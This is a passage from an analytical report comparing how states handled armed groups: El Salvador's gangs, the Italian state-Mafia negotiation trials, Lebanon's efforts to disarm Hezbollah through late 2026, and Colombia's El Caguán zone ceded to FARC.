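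The opposite argument is that the Bukele-era dealings gave the state time and information to destroy the gangs. The time certainly helped, because in 2021 Bukele's party won a large majority in the legislature and immediately replaced the attorney general and the judges of the constitutional chamber, the court that had removed the minister behind the truce in 2013. By 2022 no court was likely to stop mass arrests. If the gangs helped the ruling party win votes, as the US Treasury and others allege, they helped remove the legal limits that had protected them.

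The claim about information has less support. Officials must have learned something from the talks about who led each gang and whose orders members obeyed, but many of those leaders were already in prison. When the state made arrests, it often seems not to have known who its enemies were. Police acted on anonymous calls, and the 93,694 arrests exceed the 2013 estimate of all gang members, in and out of prison, by more than 20,000. Because the state held so many people, it had less need for precise information.

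None of this shows that Bukele planned to destroy the gangs while he was dealing with them, and he may have been content with a quiet arrangement until it broke down. MS-13's leaders had some reason to think that a weekend of killings would bring better terms, because a high murder count had driven an earlier government to negotiate. They misjudged how much easier a crackdown had become for a president who could suspend constitutional rights with one vote in the legislature and whose voters would approve.

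## Did Italy give way to the Mafia's bombs in 1992 and 1993?

Thirty years before MS-13's weekend of killings, the Sicilian Mafia, or Cosa Nostra, also used high-profile murders to press a government for better terms. Prosecutors later alleged that Italy eased prison conditions for more than 300 inmates in response. After a decade of trials, the courts concluded that the Mafia had made a threat, but that prosecutors had not proved it reached the government.

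Cosa Nostra had long coexisted with parts of the Italian state. Its bosses delivered votes, and some politicians gave them public contracts and protection in return. The "maxi-trial", which opened in Palermo in 1986, was the most serious attempt to end this arrangement. Prosecutors charged 475 suspected mafiosi, relying heavily on the testimony of former bosses, and the court convicted 338. Cosa Nostra's leaders hoped that higher courts would overturn the verdicts, but Italy's supreme court, the Corte di Cassazione, upheld them on 30 January 1992.

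### The bombs and the prisons

On 12 March 1992 the Mafia killed Salvo Lima, a politician whom investigators regarded as its link to the national government. On 23 May a bomb under the motorway at Capaci, near Palermo, killed Giovanni Falcone, the magistrate most closely associated with the maxi-trial, along with his wife and three police guards. A car bomb in Palermo on 19 July killed Falcone's colleague Paolo Borsellino and five guards.

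Between the two bombings, the government issued a decree that let the justice minister suspend normal prison rules for certain inmates when public order required it. The regime is called 41-bis, after the article of the prison law that contains it. It isolates prisoners almost completely, which makes it hard for a boss to run his organisation from a cell. After Borsellino's death, the ministry put many mafiosi under it.

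The Carabinieri, Italy's military police, arrested Cosa Nostra's leader, Salvatore Riina, on 15 January 1993. His allies then took the campaign to the mainland. Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Berlusconi e Dell'Utri, archiviate le accuse per le stragi di mafia* (2026) lists the attacks. On 27 May a car bomb in Florence killed five people and badly damaged the city's artistic heritage. Another killed five in Milan on the night of 27 July, and within hours two bombs damaged churches in Rome but killed nobody. An attack on Rome's Olympic stadium on 23 January 1994 failed because the trigger malfunctioned. The campaign was violent lobbying, like Pablo Escobar's campaign against extradition.

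### The alleged deal

After Falcone's murder, officers of the ROS, a special operations unit of the Carabinieri, approached Vito Ciancimino, a former mayor of Palermo who was close to the Mafia's leaders. Mario Mori, the unit's deputy commander, and Giuseppe De Donno asked him what it would take to stop the killings, with the approval of their commander, Antonio Subranni. Ciancimino passed the question on to the leaders through another mafioso, Antonino Cinà. The officers' lawyers later described the contacts as ordinary police work, meant to turn Ciancimino into an informer who could help catch fugitives.

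The Mafia allegedly replied with a written list of demands, the *papello*. Ciancimino's son Massimo gave prosecutors a copy in 2009. Its 12 demands include a review of the maxi-trial verdicts, the abolition of 41-bis, changes to the law on mafiosi who testify, and house arrest for convicts over 70. The copy is weak evidence by itself because Massimo had serious credibility problems. In 2018 a court sentenced him to eight years for slandering a former police chief, the news site Blitz Quotidiano reported.

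The alleged concession came in November 1993, when the justice minister, Giovanni Conso, let the 41-bis orders on 334 prisoners expire. Some prison officials had wanted a softer policy since before the mainland bombings. In a note to Conso on 6 March, quoted by Blitz Quotidiano, the head of the prison administration called 41-bis an emergency measure that could not continue indefinitely. In June his successor suggested cutting the number of bosses under it by 10 percent.

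Conso gave two explanations, 17 years apart. On 3 November 1993 he told a parliamentary committee that he was complying with a July ruling of the Constitutional Court. The ministry had previously justified its orders with general reasons, and the ruling required reasons specific to each prisoner. He said new orders with proper reasons were being prepared.

In November 2010 he told parliament's Antimafia Commission that he had let 140 orders lapse to prevent new massacres in Italy, according to l'Unità (2010). He said he had made the decision alone, without any negotiation. Prosecutors doubted this and placed him under investigation for giving them false information. Sebastiano Ardita, a magistrate and former senior prisons official, also disputed his account, testifying that the decision had come out of intense discussion, Blitz Quotidiano reported.

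Both explanations could be true, since a minister might welcome a legal reason for something he already wanted to do. If the second is true, Conso gave way to the bombs, but he could have done so without making a deal.

It would also have been an odd deal, because Conso decided to renew all 232 orders due to expire at the end of January, which covered the more prominent mafiosi. According to Blitz Quotidiano, Giuseppe Pisanu, who chaired the Antimafia Commission in 2010, asked why the state would negotiate an agreement that rewarded followers and punished the top bosses. In 2012, El Salvador's government instead rewarded the leaders, who could make their members comply.

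### Three courts, three answers

The charge was threatening a political body of the state. Italian law does not forbid negotiating with the Mafia, so the prosecution had to show that the bosses had threatened the government and that the officers had knowingly helped them. The Corte di Cassazione (2023) describes how each court dealt with these questions.

The Palermo assize court largely accepted the prosecution's account in April 2018. It found that the threat had reached Conso by November 1993 and that he had let the orders lapse because of it. It convicted the officers along with the mafiosi, reasoning that the officers' approach had encouraged the bosses to blackmail the state and helped them do it. The court also convicted Marcello Dell'Utri, a close associate of Silvio Berlusconi, of passing on a new threat after Berlusconi became prime minister in 1994.

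In September 2021 the appeal court agreed that the contacts had taken place and that the threat had reached Conso. But it acquitted the officers because they had meant to stop the massacres, not to help the Mafia threaten anyone. According to the judges, the officers knew that Cosa Nostra was divided and hoped to jail its most dangerous bosses, which would indirectly favour a faction that was still criminal but less of a threat to the public. If so, this was a form of conditional repression inside a single organisation.

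The appeal judges still thought the plan reckless. They found that the officers had helped turn general intimidation into a specific demand by asking for terms. They acquitted Dell'Utri for lack of firm proof that he had passed the threat on to Berlusconi as prime minister.

The Corte di Cassazione issued the final ruling on 27 April 2023. In its press statement, the court confirmed that Mafia leaders had tried to coerce three successive governments by threatening further massacres, but said it had not been proved that the threat reached Conso.

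The appeal court had relied on a meeting on 22 October 1993 between Mori and Francesco Di Maggio, deputy head of the prison administration. It inferred that Mori had told Di Maggio about the Mafia's demands and internal split, and from this it inferred that Di Maggio had told Conso. The supreme court held that judges cannot build one presumption on another. Mori and a colleague who was present denied discussing the subject. Di Maggio had died before the case began, but there was evidence that he strongly opposed relaxing 41-bis and argued with Conso about it.

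The appeal court had also failed to rule out other explanations for the lapse. Conso might have been following the Constitutional Court, as he said at the time, or responding to humanitarian appeals from Italy's president and prison chaplains. He could have learned of the Mafia's split without Mori's help, because two police agencies had described it in memos that August.

Without proof that the threat had arrived, the crime was only an attempt, and the time limit for prosecuting it had expired in January 2015. The supreme court cleared the officers completely. It found no evidence that they had caused or encouraged the blackmail, because Cosa Nostra had been waging its campaign since Lima's murder. The judges also criticised the lower courts for taking a "historiographic" approach to a criminal trial, as Gazzetta del Sud's *Il processo non è un tema di storia* (2023) reported.

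| Defendant | 2018 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leoluca Bagarella, Mafia boss | 28 years | 27 years | Time-barred |
| Antonino Cinà, mafioso | 12 years | 12 years | Time-barred |
| Mori and Subranni | 12 years each | Acquitted for lack of intent | Acquitted of any part in the crime |
| De Donno | 8 years | Acquitted for lack of intent | Acquitted of any part in the crime |
| Dell'Utri | 12 years | Acquitted | Acquittal upheld |

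The court found only that the prosecution had not ruled out the possibility that Conso acted for legal reasons. It saw no use in a retrial because Conso and Di Maggio were dead and the surviving participants had already testified.

Prosecutors in Florence were investigating whether anyone outside Cosa Nostra had instigated the 1993 bombings, perhaps to help Berlusconi's new party. On 15 January 2026 a judge dismissed the case against Dell'Utri. She found no concrete evidence of direct contact between Cosa Nostra and Berlusconi, who had died in 2023. Il Quotidiano del Sud reported that it was the sixth dismissal in that line of inquiry.

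The judge also dismissed a case against Mori, whom the Florence prosecutors had accused of knowing that bombings were coming and failing to prevent them. According to La Verità's *Stragi del 1993, archiviato Mario Mori* (2026), Mori had not been officially told of the dismissal when the press reported it months later. He had complained that he had been tried in Palermo for seeking a deal to stop the massacres, while he was being investigated in Florence for not stopping them. Salvatore Baiardo was still on trial in a related case when the Dell'Utri decision became public, according to Toscana TV's *Firenze*. He is accused of trying to protect Berlusconi and Dell'Utri by undermining witnesses.

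### What the bombs achieved

The lapse of the 334 orders is the only substantial benefit Cosa Nostra may have gained, and it did little for the leaders. The maxi-trial convictions stood. The same unit that had talked to Ciancimino arrested Riina, who went to prison for life.

The 41-bis regime also survived. In March 2002 Pietro Aglieri, an imprisoned boss, wrote to prosecutors proposing that mafiosi recognise the state's authority in exchange for lighter penalties, including a relaxation of 41-bis. That July Bagarella, Riina's brother-in-law, read out a protest petition by video link during a court hearing, according to a report published by the lower house of parliament. Parliament made the regime permanent in December.

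The bombs greatly increased the harm of tolerating the Mafia, *t* in the first section's calculation. Politicians could ignore extortion in Sicily, but not the murder of two famous magistrates or car bombs in Florence and Milan. The threat of more bombs also raised *h*, the harm to expect from a failed crackdown, as Riina presumably intended. But he was already inflicting much of that harm, so the state had less to lose by fighting.

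### Did a concession or arrests end the bombing?

Mafia bombings of the general public ended after January 1994. The timing is weak evidence that Conso's gesture worked, though his 2010 testimony could suggest that it did. The last deadly bombing was in July 1993, before there was any concession. More than two months after the orders lapsed, the Mafia tried to bomb the Olympic stadium, and the attack failed only because of a faulty trigger.

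The lapse may have worked more slowly, by helping mafiosi who wanted to stop the campaign prevail over those who did not. Conso may have hoped for this, and a slow effect would explain why the hardliners still tried to bomb the stadium. But no court established that the lapse had this effect, and hardliners could equally have taken it as a sign that bombing worked.

The timing fits arrests better. L'Unità dates the end of the killings to the arrest in January 1994 of the brothers Filippo and Giuseppe Graviano, whom courts later convicted of organising the bombings. Yet Riina's arrest a year earlier had not prevented the mainland campaign, and Bagarella, one of its strongest supporters, remained free until 1995.

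The arrests probably mattered most because the bosses who remained favoured less violence. One of the memos from August 1993 cited a former boss, Salvatore Cancemi, who described a conflict between one Mafia that wanted massacres and another that was "pacifist and almost resigned". As the state caught the leaders of the first group, control passed to Bernardo Provenzano, an old ally of Riina's who had come to favour a quieter approach. Under him Cosa Nostra largely stopped attacking the state and concentrated on extortion and public contracts. This made it much easier to tolerate, though the police kept pursuing its members.

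Prosecutors suspected that the quiet was part of the deal and that the Carabinieri had protected Provenzano in return. They charged Mori with letting Provenzano escape in 1995, but the courts acquitted Mori in a verdict that became final in 2017. Even without a deal, Provenzano had reason to avoid more bombings, because they had brought his colleagues life sentences and isolation. He stayed free until April 2006, when police found him in a farmhouse near Corleone, his home town. He died ten years later, still under 41-bis.

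## How did Hezbollah keep its weapons, and why is Lebanon now trying to take them?

Hezbollah is a Shia movement that Iran helped to found after Israel invaded Lebanon in 1982. Unlike the Mafia under Provenzano, which survived by keeping quiet, Hezbollah kept its weapons openly for more than three decades, with the approval of successive Lebanese cabinets. It won seats in parliament, ran schools and hospitals, and built a force stronger than the national army. In August 2025 the cabinet decided to disarm it. By December 2026 the government had also banned its military activity and sent a case about its explosives to a special security court, but Hezbollah still refused to give up its weapons.

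### An exemption for "resistance"

Lebanese members of parliament reached the Taif Agreement in Saudi Arabia in October 1989 to end the country's civil war. It required all militias to disband and hand their weapons to the state within six months. The text makes no exception for Hezbollah, but it calls for all necessary steps to free Lebanon from Israeli occupation, and Israel then held a strip of the south. When the cabinet ordered the militias to dissolve in 1991, it treated Hezbollah as a resistance movement rather than a militia. Hezbollah was the only faction that kept its weapons after the war, according to *Lebanon wants army plan to disarm Hezbollah by end of year* (Hairsine, 2025).

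Syria made this exemption possible. It had tens of thousands of soldiers in Lebanon and a decisive say in who governed there. Hezbollah's attacks also put pressure on Israel while Syria was trying to recover the Golan Heights. Some Lebanese politicians would have liked Hezbollah to disarm, but they were not free to insist on it, so in its early years the exemption was partly a way for Syria to sponsor Hezbollah through the Lebanese government.

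Hezbollah and Israel also came to fight under agreed rules. In April 1996 Israel bombarded Lebanon for 16 days to stop rocket fire, and its shells killed more than 100 civilians sheltering in a United Nations compound at Qana. The understanding that ended the campaign barred armed groups in Lebanon from attacking Israeli territory, and barred Israel and its local allies from firing on Lebanese civilians. It also prohibited launching attacks from populated areas. A committee of American, French, Syrian, Lebanese and Israeli officials heard complaints. Hezbollah could still attack Israeli soldiers inside Lebanon.

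Israel left the occupied strip in May 2000, which removed the main reason for the exemption. Hezbollah and the Lebanese government then justified the exemption by citing Israel's control of the Shebaa Farms, a small area that Lebanon claims and the UN regards as Syrian.

In September 2004, UN Security Council resolution 1559 called on foreign forces to leave Lebanon and on all militias to disarm. Syria withdrew its troops in April 2005, after the murder of the former prime minister Rafik Hariri set off mass protests. Hezbollah kept its weapons and joined the cabinet for the first time that July. The government still maintained that Hezbollah was a resistance movement, not a militia.

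A year later, Hezbollah captured two Israeli soldiers in a cross-border raid. The war that followed lasted 34 days and killed more than 1,100 people in Lebanon and about 160 Israelis. Resolution 1701, which ended it, allowed only the state and UN peacekeepers to have weapons between the Israeli border and the Litani River. The Lebanese army moved into the area but made little effort to find Hezbollah's weapons as long as the group kept them hidden.

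### May 2008

In May 2008, the cabinet tested how far it could enforce its authority over Hezbollah. Prime Minister Fouad Siniora led a coalition with Western and Saudi support. The ministers from Hezbollah and Amal, the other main Shia party, had resigned in November 2006, and the presidency had been vacant since November 2007.

On 6 May, the cabinet declared Hezbollah's private telephone network illegal and a threat to state security. Its cables were hard for Israel to jam, and Hezbollah regarded the network as part of its arsenal. The cabinet also removed the head of security at Beirut airport, where Hezbollah was allegedly using cameras to watch a runway.

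A trade union strike the next day turned into street fighting, and Hezbollah's supporters blocked the airport road. On 8 May Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, called the cabinet's decision a declaration of war and threatened to cut off any hand that touched the group's weapons. Hezbollah and its allies, including Amal, began seizing west Beirut within hours and controlled most of it by the end of 9 May. By then they had also routed fighters loyal to Saad Hariri, Rafik's son and the main Sunni leader, and forced his television station off the air.

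The army did not fight either side, but took over positions as Hezbollah's men left them. On 10 May it announced that the airport official would keep his job and that it would deal with the telephone network without harming the resistance. Hezbollah began to withdraw from Beirut's streets, but fighting spread to the Druze villages in the mountains and to the north. On 14 May, after more than 60 people had died, the cabinet cancelled both decisions.

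Arab League mediators then took Lebanon's leaders to Qatar, where they reached the Doha Agreement on 21 May. They agreed to make the army commander, Michel Suleiman, president. They also agreed to form a 30-member cabinet in which the majority named 16 ministers, the opposition 11 and the president 3. The opposition's 11 seats were one more than a third, enough to block major decisions or, by resigning together, to bring down the government. The parties also promised not to use weapons for political gain.

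Hezbollah had always said that its weapons were only for use against Israel, and the takeover badly damaged that claim. But it also showed ministers that Hezbollah would use force at home and that the army would not stop it. Ministers had failed to enforce a decision about the group's telephone cables, so they had little reason to attempt one about its rockets. In 2008 and 2009, new cabinets issued policy statements affirming the right of Lebanon's people, army and resistance to liberate occupied land.

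### What held the arrangement up

The army had split along sectarian lines during the civil war, and its commanders feared that an order to attack Hezbollah would split it again. Many soldiers are Shia and have relatives who support Hezbollah or Amal. The state might therefore have lost its army in a failed campaign without removing Hezbollah.

Hezbollah also had a large constituency among the Shia, who had long been poor and politically weak. Many of them relied on the group for services and protection. It was less popular with other Lebanese, and Hairsine cites an Arab Barometer poll from early 2024 in which relatively few Lebanese supported it. But Lebanon divides public offices by sect, so a cabinet without Shia ministers lacks legitimacy, and Hezbollah and Amal could usually decide whether a cabinet had any.

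Iran provided money, training and weapons, much of it through Syria, so the Lebanese state could not weaken Hezbollah by cutting off its funds. Finally, the group's claimed purpose made it hard to argue for disarmament. As long as Israel held or threatened Lebanese land, anyone who wanted Hezbollah to disarm had to say who would defend the south, and the army was too weak to be a convincing answer.

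Hezbollah could sometimes replace one of these supports with another. When Syrian troops left Lebanon in 2005, Hezbollah made up for some of the lost protection by joining the cabinet. In Staniland's terms, the result was limited cooperation, at times close to an alliance.

### Wars Lebanon did not choose

The worst consequence for Lebanon was that its government no longer controlled whether the country went to war. After the 2006 war, Nasrallah said he would not have ordered the raid if he had known what it would lead to. He had ordered it without the government, which said it had not known about the raid. Hezbollah later sent thousands of fighters to support Bashar al-Assad in Syria's civil war, even though Lebanon's main parties had agreed in 2012 to keep the country out of regional conflicts.

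In October 2023 Hezbollah began firing at Israel in support of Hamas. Israeli attacks killed as many as 4,000 people in Lebanon before a ceasefire in November 2024, according to TRT World. Hezbollah opened fire again in March 2026, two days after American and Israeli strikes on Iran killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. By late June this second war had killed more than 4,000 people and displaced more than a million, according to official Lebanese figures cited in *Key points in US-mediated framework between Israel, Lebanon* (Ozkan, 2026).

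Arab News' *How Lebanon’s Hezbollah explosives case became a test of state authority* describes a UN human rights report from December 2026 that found reasonable grounds to believe Israel had committed war crimes in Lebanon since March. The report said Hezbollah's presence did not justify destroying 60 villages and 23,000 homes. It also classed Hezbollah's attacks on civilians in northern Israel as war crimes.

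### How Israel changed Lebanon's choice

In the autumn of 2024 Israel killed Nasrallah and many of his commanders, invaded the south and destroyed much of the group's arsenal. Syrian rebels overthrew Assad that December, cutting Iran's main land route for supplying Hezbollah. In January 2025 Lebanon's parliament elected the army commander, Joseph Aoun, as president, ending a two-year vacancy. The new prime minister, Nawaf Salam, formed a government that dropped the wording about people, army and resistance from its policy statement.

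The ceasefire text, PA-X's *Announcement of a Cessation of Hostilities and Related Commitments* (2024), committed Lebanon and Israel to fully implementing resolution 1701, which called for the full implementation of earlier resolutions. Those demands were about two decades old and had not led to disarmament. The departure of Syrian troops had not led to it either, so losing a patron was probably not enough to explain the change. The war best explains the timing, because it weakened Hezbollah militarily and made it harder for the group to block a president and government that wanted it to disarm.

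Israel also made toleration more harmful to Lebanon by continuing to strike the country while Hezbollah was armed. In the first section's invented example, tolerating a group did the state 2 units of harm a year, and fighting became the better choice only if that harm exceeded 5.2. Suppose a foreign army weakens the group, so that the chance of defeating it rises from 0.3 to 0.5 and the yearly harm after a failed campaign falls from 6 to 4. The threshold drops to 3, and toleration is still the better choice. But if foreign attacks add another 2 units a year to the harm from toleration, the total reaches 4 and fighting becomes the better choice.

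This assumes that the attacks stop once the state moves against the group. If Israel would keep bombing just as much whether Lebanon tolerated Hezbollah or fought it, the bombing would give Lebanon no reason to act. So when Israel keeps striking while the Lebanese army is making progress, it weakens the incentive the strikes are supposed to create.

### More decisions than weapons

| Date | Decision or announcement | What happened to the weapons |
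|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Cabinet asks the army for a disarmament plan | Nothing immediately |
| September 2025 | Cabinet welcomes the army's plan | Army clears sites in the south |
| January 2026 | Army declares the first phase complete | Hezbollah still able to fight in the south in March |
| March 2026 | Cabinet bans Hezbollah's military activity | Ban largely unenforced |
| June 2026 | Lebanon signs a framework with Israel | Hezbollah rejects it and keeps its arms |
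| December 2026 | Cabinet refers the explosives case to a special court | Case concerns one truckload, seized in October |

On 5 August 2025 the cabinet asked the army to plan how to bring all weapons under state control by the end of the year. Two days later it approved the goals of a proposal from the American envoy Tom Barrack. According to TRT World, Lebanon would commit to full disarmament and begin within 60 days, while Israel started to withdraw. Further withdrawal and reconstruction money would follow, and the last phase would dismantle Hezbollah's remaining heavy weapons. Hezbollah called the government's move a "grave sin" and said it would treat it as nonexistent.

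The cabinet became more cautious when the army presented its plan on 5 September. The information minister said the government welcomed the plan, but Dawn noted that he did not say the cabinet had formally passed it. Ministers kept the details secret and asked for monthly reports, and the army was to proceed within its "limited" capabilities, according to Al-Monitor (2025). All five Shia ministers walked out as the army chief came in.

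The first phase covered the area south of the Litani, where the army deployed around 10,000 soldiers (The National, 2026). *The Completion of the First Phase of Hezbollah's Disarmament*, by the Meir Amit Center, an Israeli research centre, says the army reported confiscating weapons and sealing tunnels. It also cites a press report that UN peacekeepers had found more than 360 weapons depots and passed them to the army. On 8 January 2026 the army announced that it had achieved the phase's objectives, except in places Israel still occupied. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's office replied that the ceasefire required Hezbollah to disarm fully, according to Daily Sabah.

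These operations removed weapons, but without a published inventory of Hezbollah's arsenal, it is unclear what share they removed. The Lebanese army's claim of control also looked weaker after March, when Hezbollah fought in the area again. Long War Journal's *The Israel-Lebanon framework agreement explained* (2026) says Israeli forces later reported finding large Hezbollah installations, including an underground site 200 metres long. The journal belongs to an American think tank that strongly opposes Iran, and the discoveries are the Israeli army's claims. But the renewed fighting shows that the first phase left Hezbollah with usable weapons in the south.

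In February 2026 the government gave the army at least four months for the second phase of disarmament, north of the river. Hezbollah rejected the plan, according to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's Reuters summary, *Hezbollah rejects disarmament plan and government's four-month timeline*.

### The ban

The cabinet made its strongest decision on 2 March, hours after Hezbollah fired rockets and drones at Israel. According to *Lebanese Cabinet's Statement Following Urgent Session on Escalation* (This is Beirut, 2026), it banned all the group's military and security activities, told it to hand over its weapons and limited it to politics. The cabinet also ordered the security forces to arrest violators and the army to carry out its plan north of the Litani by all means necessary.

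Twenty-two of the 24 ministers, including Amal's, supported the ban, and only Hezbollah's two voted against it (Abou Haidar and Succar, 2026, *Lebanon ministers approve ban on Hezbollah’s military role, sparking cabinet debate*). Amal's leader, the parliament speaker Nabih Berri, felt that Hezbollah had deceived him by promising to stay out of the war, according to four political figures cited in *A longtime ally, Lebanon’s speaker Berri distances himself from Hezbollah*, a Reuters report in The Times of Israel.

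The government had diplomatic as well as military reasons for the ban. It wanted other countries' help in stopping Israel's attacks, and one official said that without the statement "no one would have even answered our phone calls". L'Orient Today's *Government announces 'total ban on any military activity' by Hezbollah* (2026), which quotes him, also reports that the army commander, Rodolph Haykal, warned of a clash with Hezbollah if the army used force. The cabinet had ordered disarmament by any means necessary, but according to one minister, Haykal, who was responsible for carrying it out, won approval after his warning to act as he saw fit.

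Enforcement was light. The analyst Elizabeth Tsurkov told Arab News that the authorities caught some Hezbollah members carrying weapons towards the south during the war and released them on bail of $10. She said that the ban and a plan to make Beirut weapons-free had largely gone unimplemented.

### Who must move first?

In early June 2026, Israel and Lebanon agreed to a ceasefire on condition that Hezbollah stop firing and remove its operatives from south of the Litani (Jewish Virtual Library, *Joint Statement of the United States of America, Republic of Lebanon*, 2026). On 26 June, the two governments signed a broader agreement in Washington (JNS, *Trilateral Framework Between the United States of America, the State of Israel*, 2026).

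Lebanon promised to disarm every non-state group, and Israel promised to withdraw in stages as independent checks confirmed the disarmament. They would start in two pilot zones. Long War Journal lists four steps for the first zone: clearing it of weapons, having an agreed third party verify this, putting the Lebanese army in sole control, and then rebuilding. Israel said it had no territorial ambitions in Lebanon and would need no military presence there once the armed groups were gone. American aid to the Lebanese army would depend on verified results.

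Hezbollah wants Israel to leave without conditions before any talks about Hezbollah's weapons, but Israel will not leave while Hezbollah is armed. Each fears that if it acts first, the other will take the gain and refuse to do its part, which is Fearon's commitment problem. Exchanging territory for disarmament one small zone at a time reduces what either side can lose if the other cheats.

But Hezbollah, which would have to give up its weapons, did not negotiate or sign the framework. The agreement denies Hezbollah any future military or security role and bars reconstruction money from reaching groups connected to it. It does not offer Hezbollah's fighters places in the army, which Iraq offered to many of its militiamen. Hezbollah's main gain would be an Israeli withdrawal, which would also remove its best argument for having weapons. Hezbollah rejected the agreement and warned of civil war.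 Amal called the agreement unbalanced and promised to obstruct it in its current form.

The Lebanese army says it lacks the capacity to disarm Hezbollah, while Long War Journal argues that the army lacks legitimacy among the population, and therefore the will. Both could be true, and more American equipment would help only with capacity. The United States has continued to favour persuasion as well as pressure. In November its envoy Mike Waltz urged Hezbollah to disarm voluntarily, according to Arab News' *US ambassador presses Hezbollah to disarm ‘voluntarily’ as Lebanon weighs security* (2026).

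### The explosives case

On 5 October 2026 security forces stopped a truck carrying about half a tonne of explosives at Dahr al-Baydar, on the mountain road to Beirut, although Israel National News' *Hezbollah's Shiite alliance shows cracks as Amal refuses to leave government* put the load at 780 kilograms. Hezbollah, unusually, claimed the shipment and said it was for use against Israel. Its opponents pointed out that bombers had used similar explosives in assassinations inside Lebanon. Prosecutors charged 13 people.

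The Lebanese Forces, a Christian party in the cabinet, wanted to send the case to the Judicial Council, a special court for crimes against state security whose verdicts nobody can appeal. Hezbollah has traditionally had more influence over the military courts. To avoid a confrontation, Berri advised against the referral in October, and the cabinet postponed it until the investigation finished, as Naharnet's *All you need to know about Thursday's Cabinet session* (2026) reported. The Lebanese Forces' ministers walked out.

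The cabinet made the referral on 1 December. *Lebanon Refers Dahr Al-Baydar Explosives Case to Judicial Council Amid Political Tensions*, published by Al-Ahed News, an outlet close to Hezbollah, reports that there was no formal vote. Hezbollah's ministers left before the decision, while Amal's objected but stayed. Salam later said he had intended to wait until after the holidays but acted sooner because the authorities had found more explosives. He also denied that anyone had pressured the government, according to Naharnet's *Salam says bust of more explosives prompted quick referral to Judicial Council* (2026). The Times of Israel's sources said that Berri, at least, had faced a threat of American sanctions and a Saudi request to accept the referral.

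Hezbollah called on its supporters to protest against the government for the first time since the cabinet decided to disarm it. They used trucks and burning tyres to block roads in Beirut, including the one to the airport. A car hit and killed a soldier during the unrest, Hürriyet Daily News reported. The next evening protesters tried to storm the government's headquarters, but soldiers drove them back.

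Hezbollah had also blocked the airport road in May 2008, but this time Amal kept its supporters at home and did not withdraw its ministers from the cabinet. The army reopened roads, and by 4 December the government had not reversed its decision. Salam called the circumstances of 2008 "totally different".

But Hezbollah had not sent its fighters into Beirut, so the army had not faced the choice it avoided in 2008. The security scholar Faysal Itani told Arab News that the government was less afraid of the group partly because it thought Hezbollah was bluffing, and that it was very hard to tell which side was right about the other. Hezbollah may be too weak to repeat the takeover, or it may have decided that one truckload of explosives was not worth a civil war. If the second explanation is right, a serious attempt to seize its main arsenal could still lead to fighting, even though the referral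 did not.

ABC Color's *Consejo de Ministros libanés aprueba elevar caso de explosivos de Hizbulá* (2026) describes progress on disarmament by then as very limited. The UN peacekeepers had found hundreds of depots in the south, but their mission was due to end on 31 December. The army would then have to search for the rest without them.

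## What do armed groups do with territory ceded during peace talks?

Lebanon and Israel planned to exchange territory for disarmament one small zone at a time. Colombia's government gave up territory first in 1998, when it withdrew its soldiers and police from an area the size of Switzerland to start peace talks with the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), a Marxist guerrilla army that had been fighting since 1964. FARC had demanded the withdrawal as a precondition, according to Amnesty International, and did not have to give up anything in return.

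The new president, Andrés Pastrana, was bargaining from a weak position. That March, FARC had overrun an elite army battalion at El Billar, in the southern jungle, and voters had elected him partly because he promised peace.

### El Caguán

The zone, usually called El Caguán, consisted of five municipalities in the south, where about 90,000 people lived. Most accounts give its area as about 42,000 square kilometres, but *El Caguán* (2013), by the Colombian peace research institute Indepaz, gives 47,000. Human Rights Watch (2001) wrote to FARC's commander, Manuel Marulanda, that nobody had consulted the residents or arranged to protect them once the police had left.

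The two sides kept fighting elsewhere in the country throughout the talks, as International Crisis Group's *Colombia's Elusive Quest for Peace* (2002) recounts. The zone had no outside monitors. FARC forced out the attorney general's staff, and one of its leaders, Raúl Reyes, told Human Rights Watch that the group could not accept judges or prosecutors because they were "repressive". The state ombudsman still took complaints but had no power to act on them. The zone was due to expire, but Pastrana kept extending it, once by eight months.

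By August 2000 the ombudsman's staff had confirmed 22 abductions and 23 killings in the zone, though they did not attribute all of them to FARC. FARC commanders admitted to some of the killings and usually said the victims were paramilitaries or spies. In April 1999 armed men in uniform seized 16-year-old Guillermo Lombana outside his home. A few days later he confessed on national television to working for the paramilitaries. His father went from one commander to another, but none would tell him whether his son was alive.

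FARC also recruited children. The ombudsman had a list of 14 children, including an 11-year-old girl, whose families said they had joined in the zone in 1999. Human Rights Watch visited several of the families and confirmed that four of the children had joined. A fifth had joined and left, and a sixth had never joined. The families said FARC had attracted the children with promises of a better life rather than forcing them to join, but many recruits could not leave afterwards.

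There is less direct evidence that FARC held kidnap victims in the zone. Human Rights Watch could not investigate this, but it considered reports from the UN human rights office and others credible. In two of the UN's cases, kidnappers seized children aged three and five in Bogotá and kept them in the zone until their families paid. Reyes denied that FARC held any kidnap victims there, according to the press report *Colombian rebels stamp their authority on zone*. The report also cites an official's claim that as many as 1,000 stolen vehicles had entered the zone.

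The military uses of the zone became clearer once FARC had left. *Guerrilla Strategy Perplexes Colombians* (2002) describes a trainee's notebook that the reporter Scott Wilson found in the abandoned camps, with mortar calculations and a table showing how far ahead of a moving helicopter to aim. FARC was also richer than ever, collecting hundreds of millions of dollars a year by taxing coca farmers, though it taxed them across much of Colombia and not only in the zone.

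The talks did produce one substantial exchange in June 2001, when FARC released more than 300 captured police and soldiers and the government freed 11 imprisoned guerrillas.

The zone also gave FARC something to lose. In January 2002 its negotiators made a rare concession to save the talks and keep the territory. The concession outraged FARC's hard-line commanders, and according to Wilson's sources, some of them thought the zone was making the leadership complacent. The next month FARC hijacked an airliner and kidnapped a senator, and on 20 February Pastrana ended the talks and sent the army back into the zone.

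The army initially stayed close to the towns. Amnesty International warned that residents were now suspected of sympathising with the guerrillas. Some victims of crimes in the zone sued the state for abandoning them, and FARC remained strong there for years, according to Colombia Reports' *Six soldiers killed in southern Colombia guerrilla attack*.

### What the state did with the same years

Pastrana's government was rearming too. In September 1999 it announced Plan Colombia, which aimed to halve drug production in six years and retake areas held by illegal armed groups. The United States had contributed more than $6 billion by 2008, according to GAO's *Plan Colombia* (2008), an audit for the US Congress. Combat Studies Institute's *From El Billar to Operations Fenix and Jaque*, a US Army study, traces the Colombian army's recovery to the Pastrana years. It says that between 1998 and 2008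 the security forces went from what many considered "the brink of disaster" to "the verge of victory".

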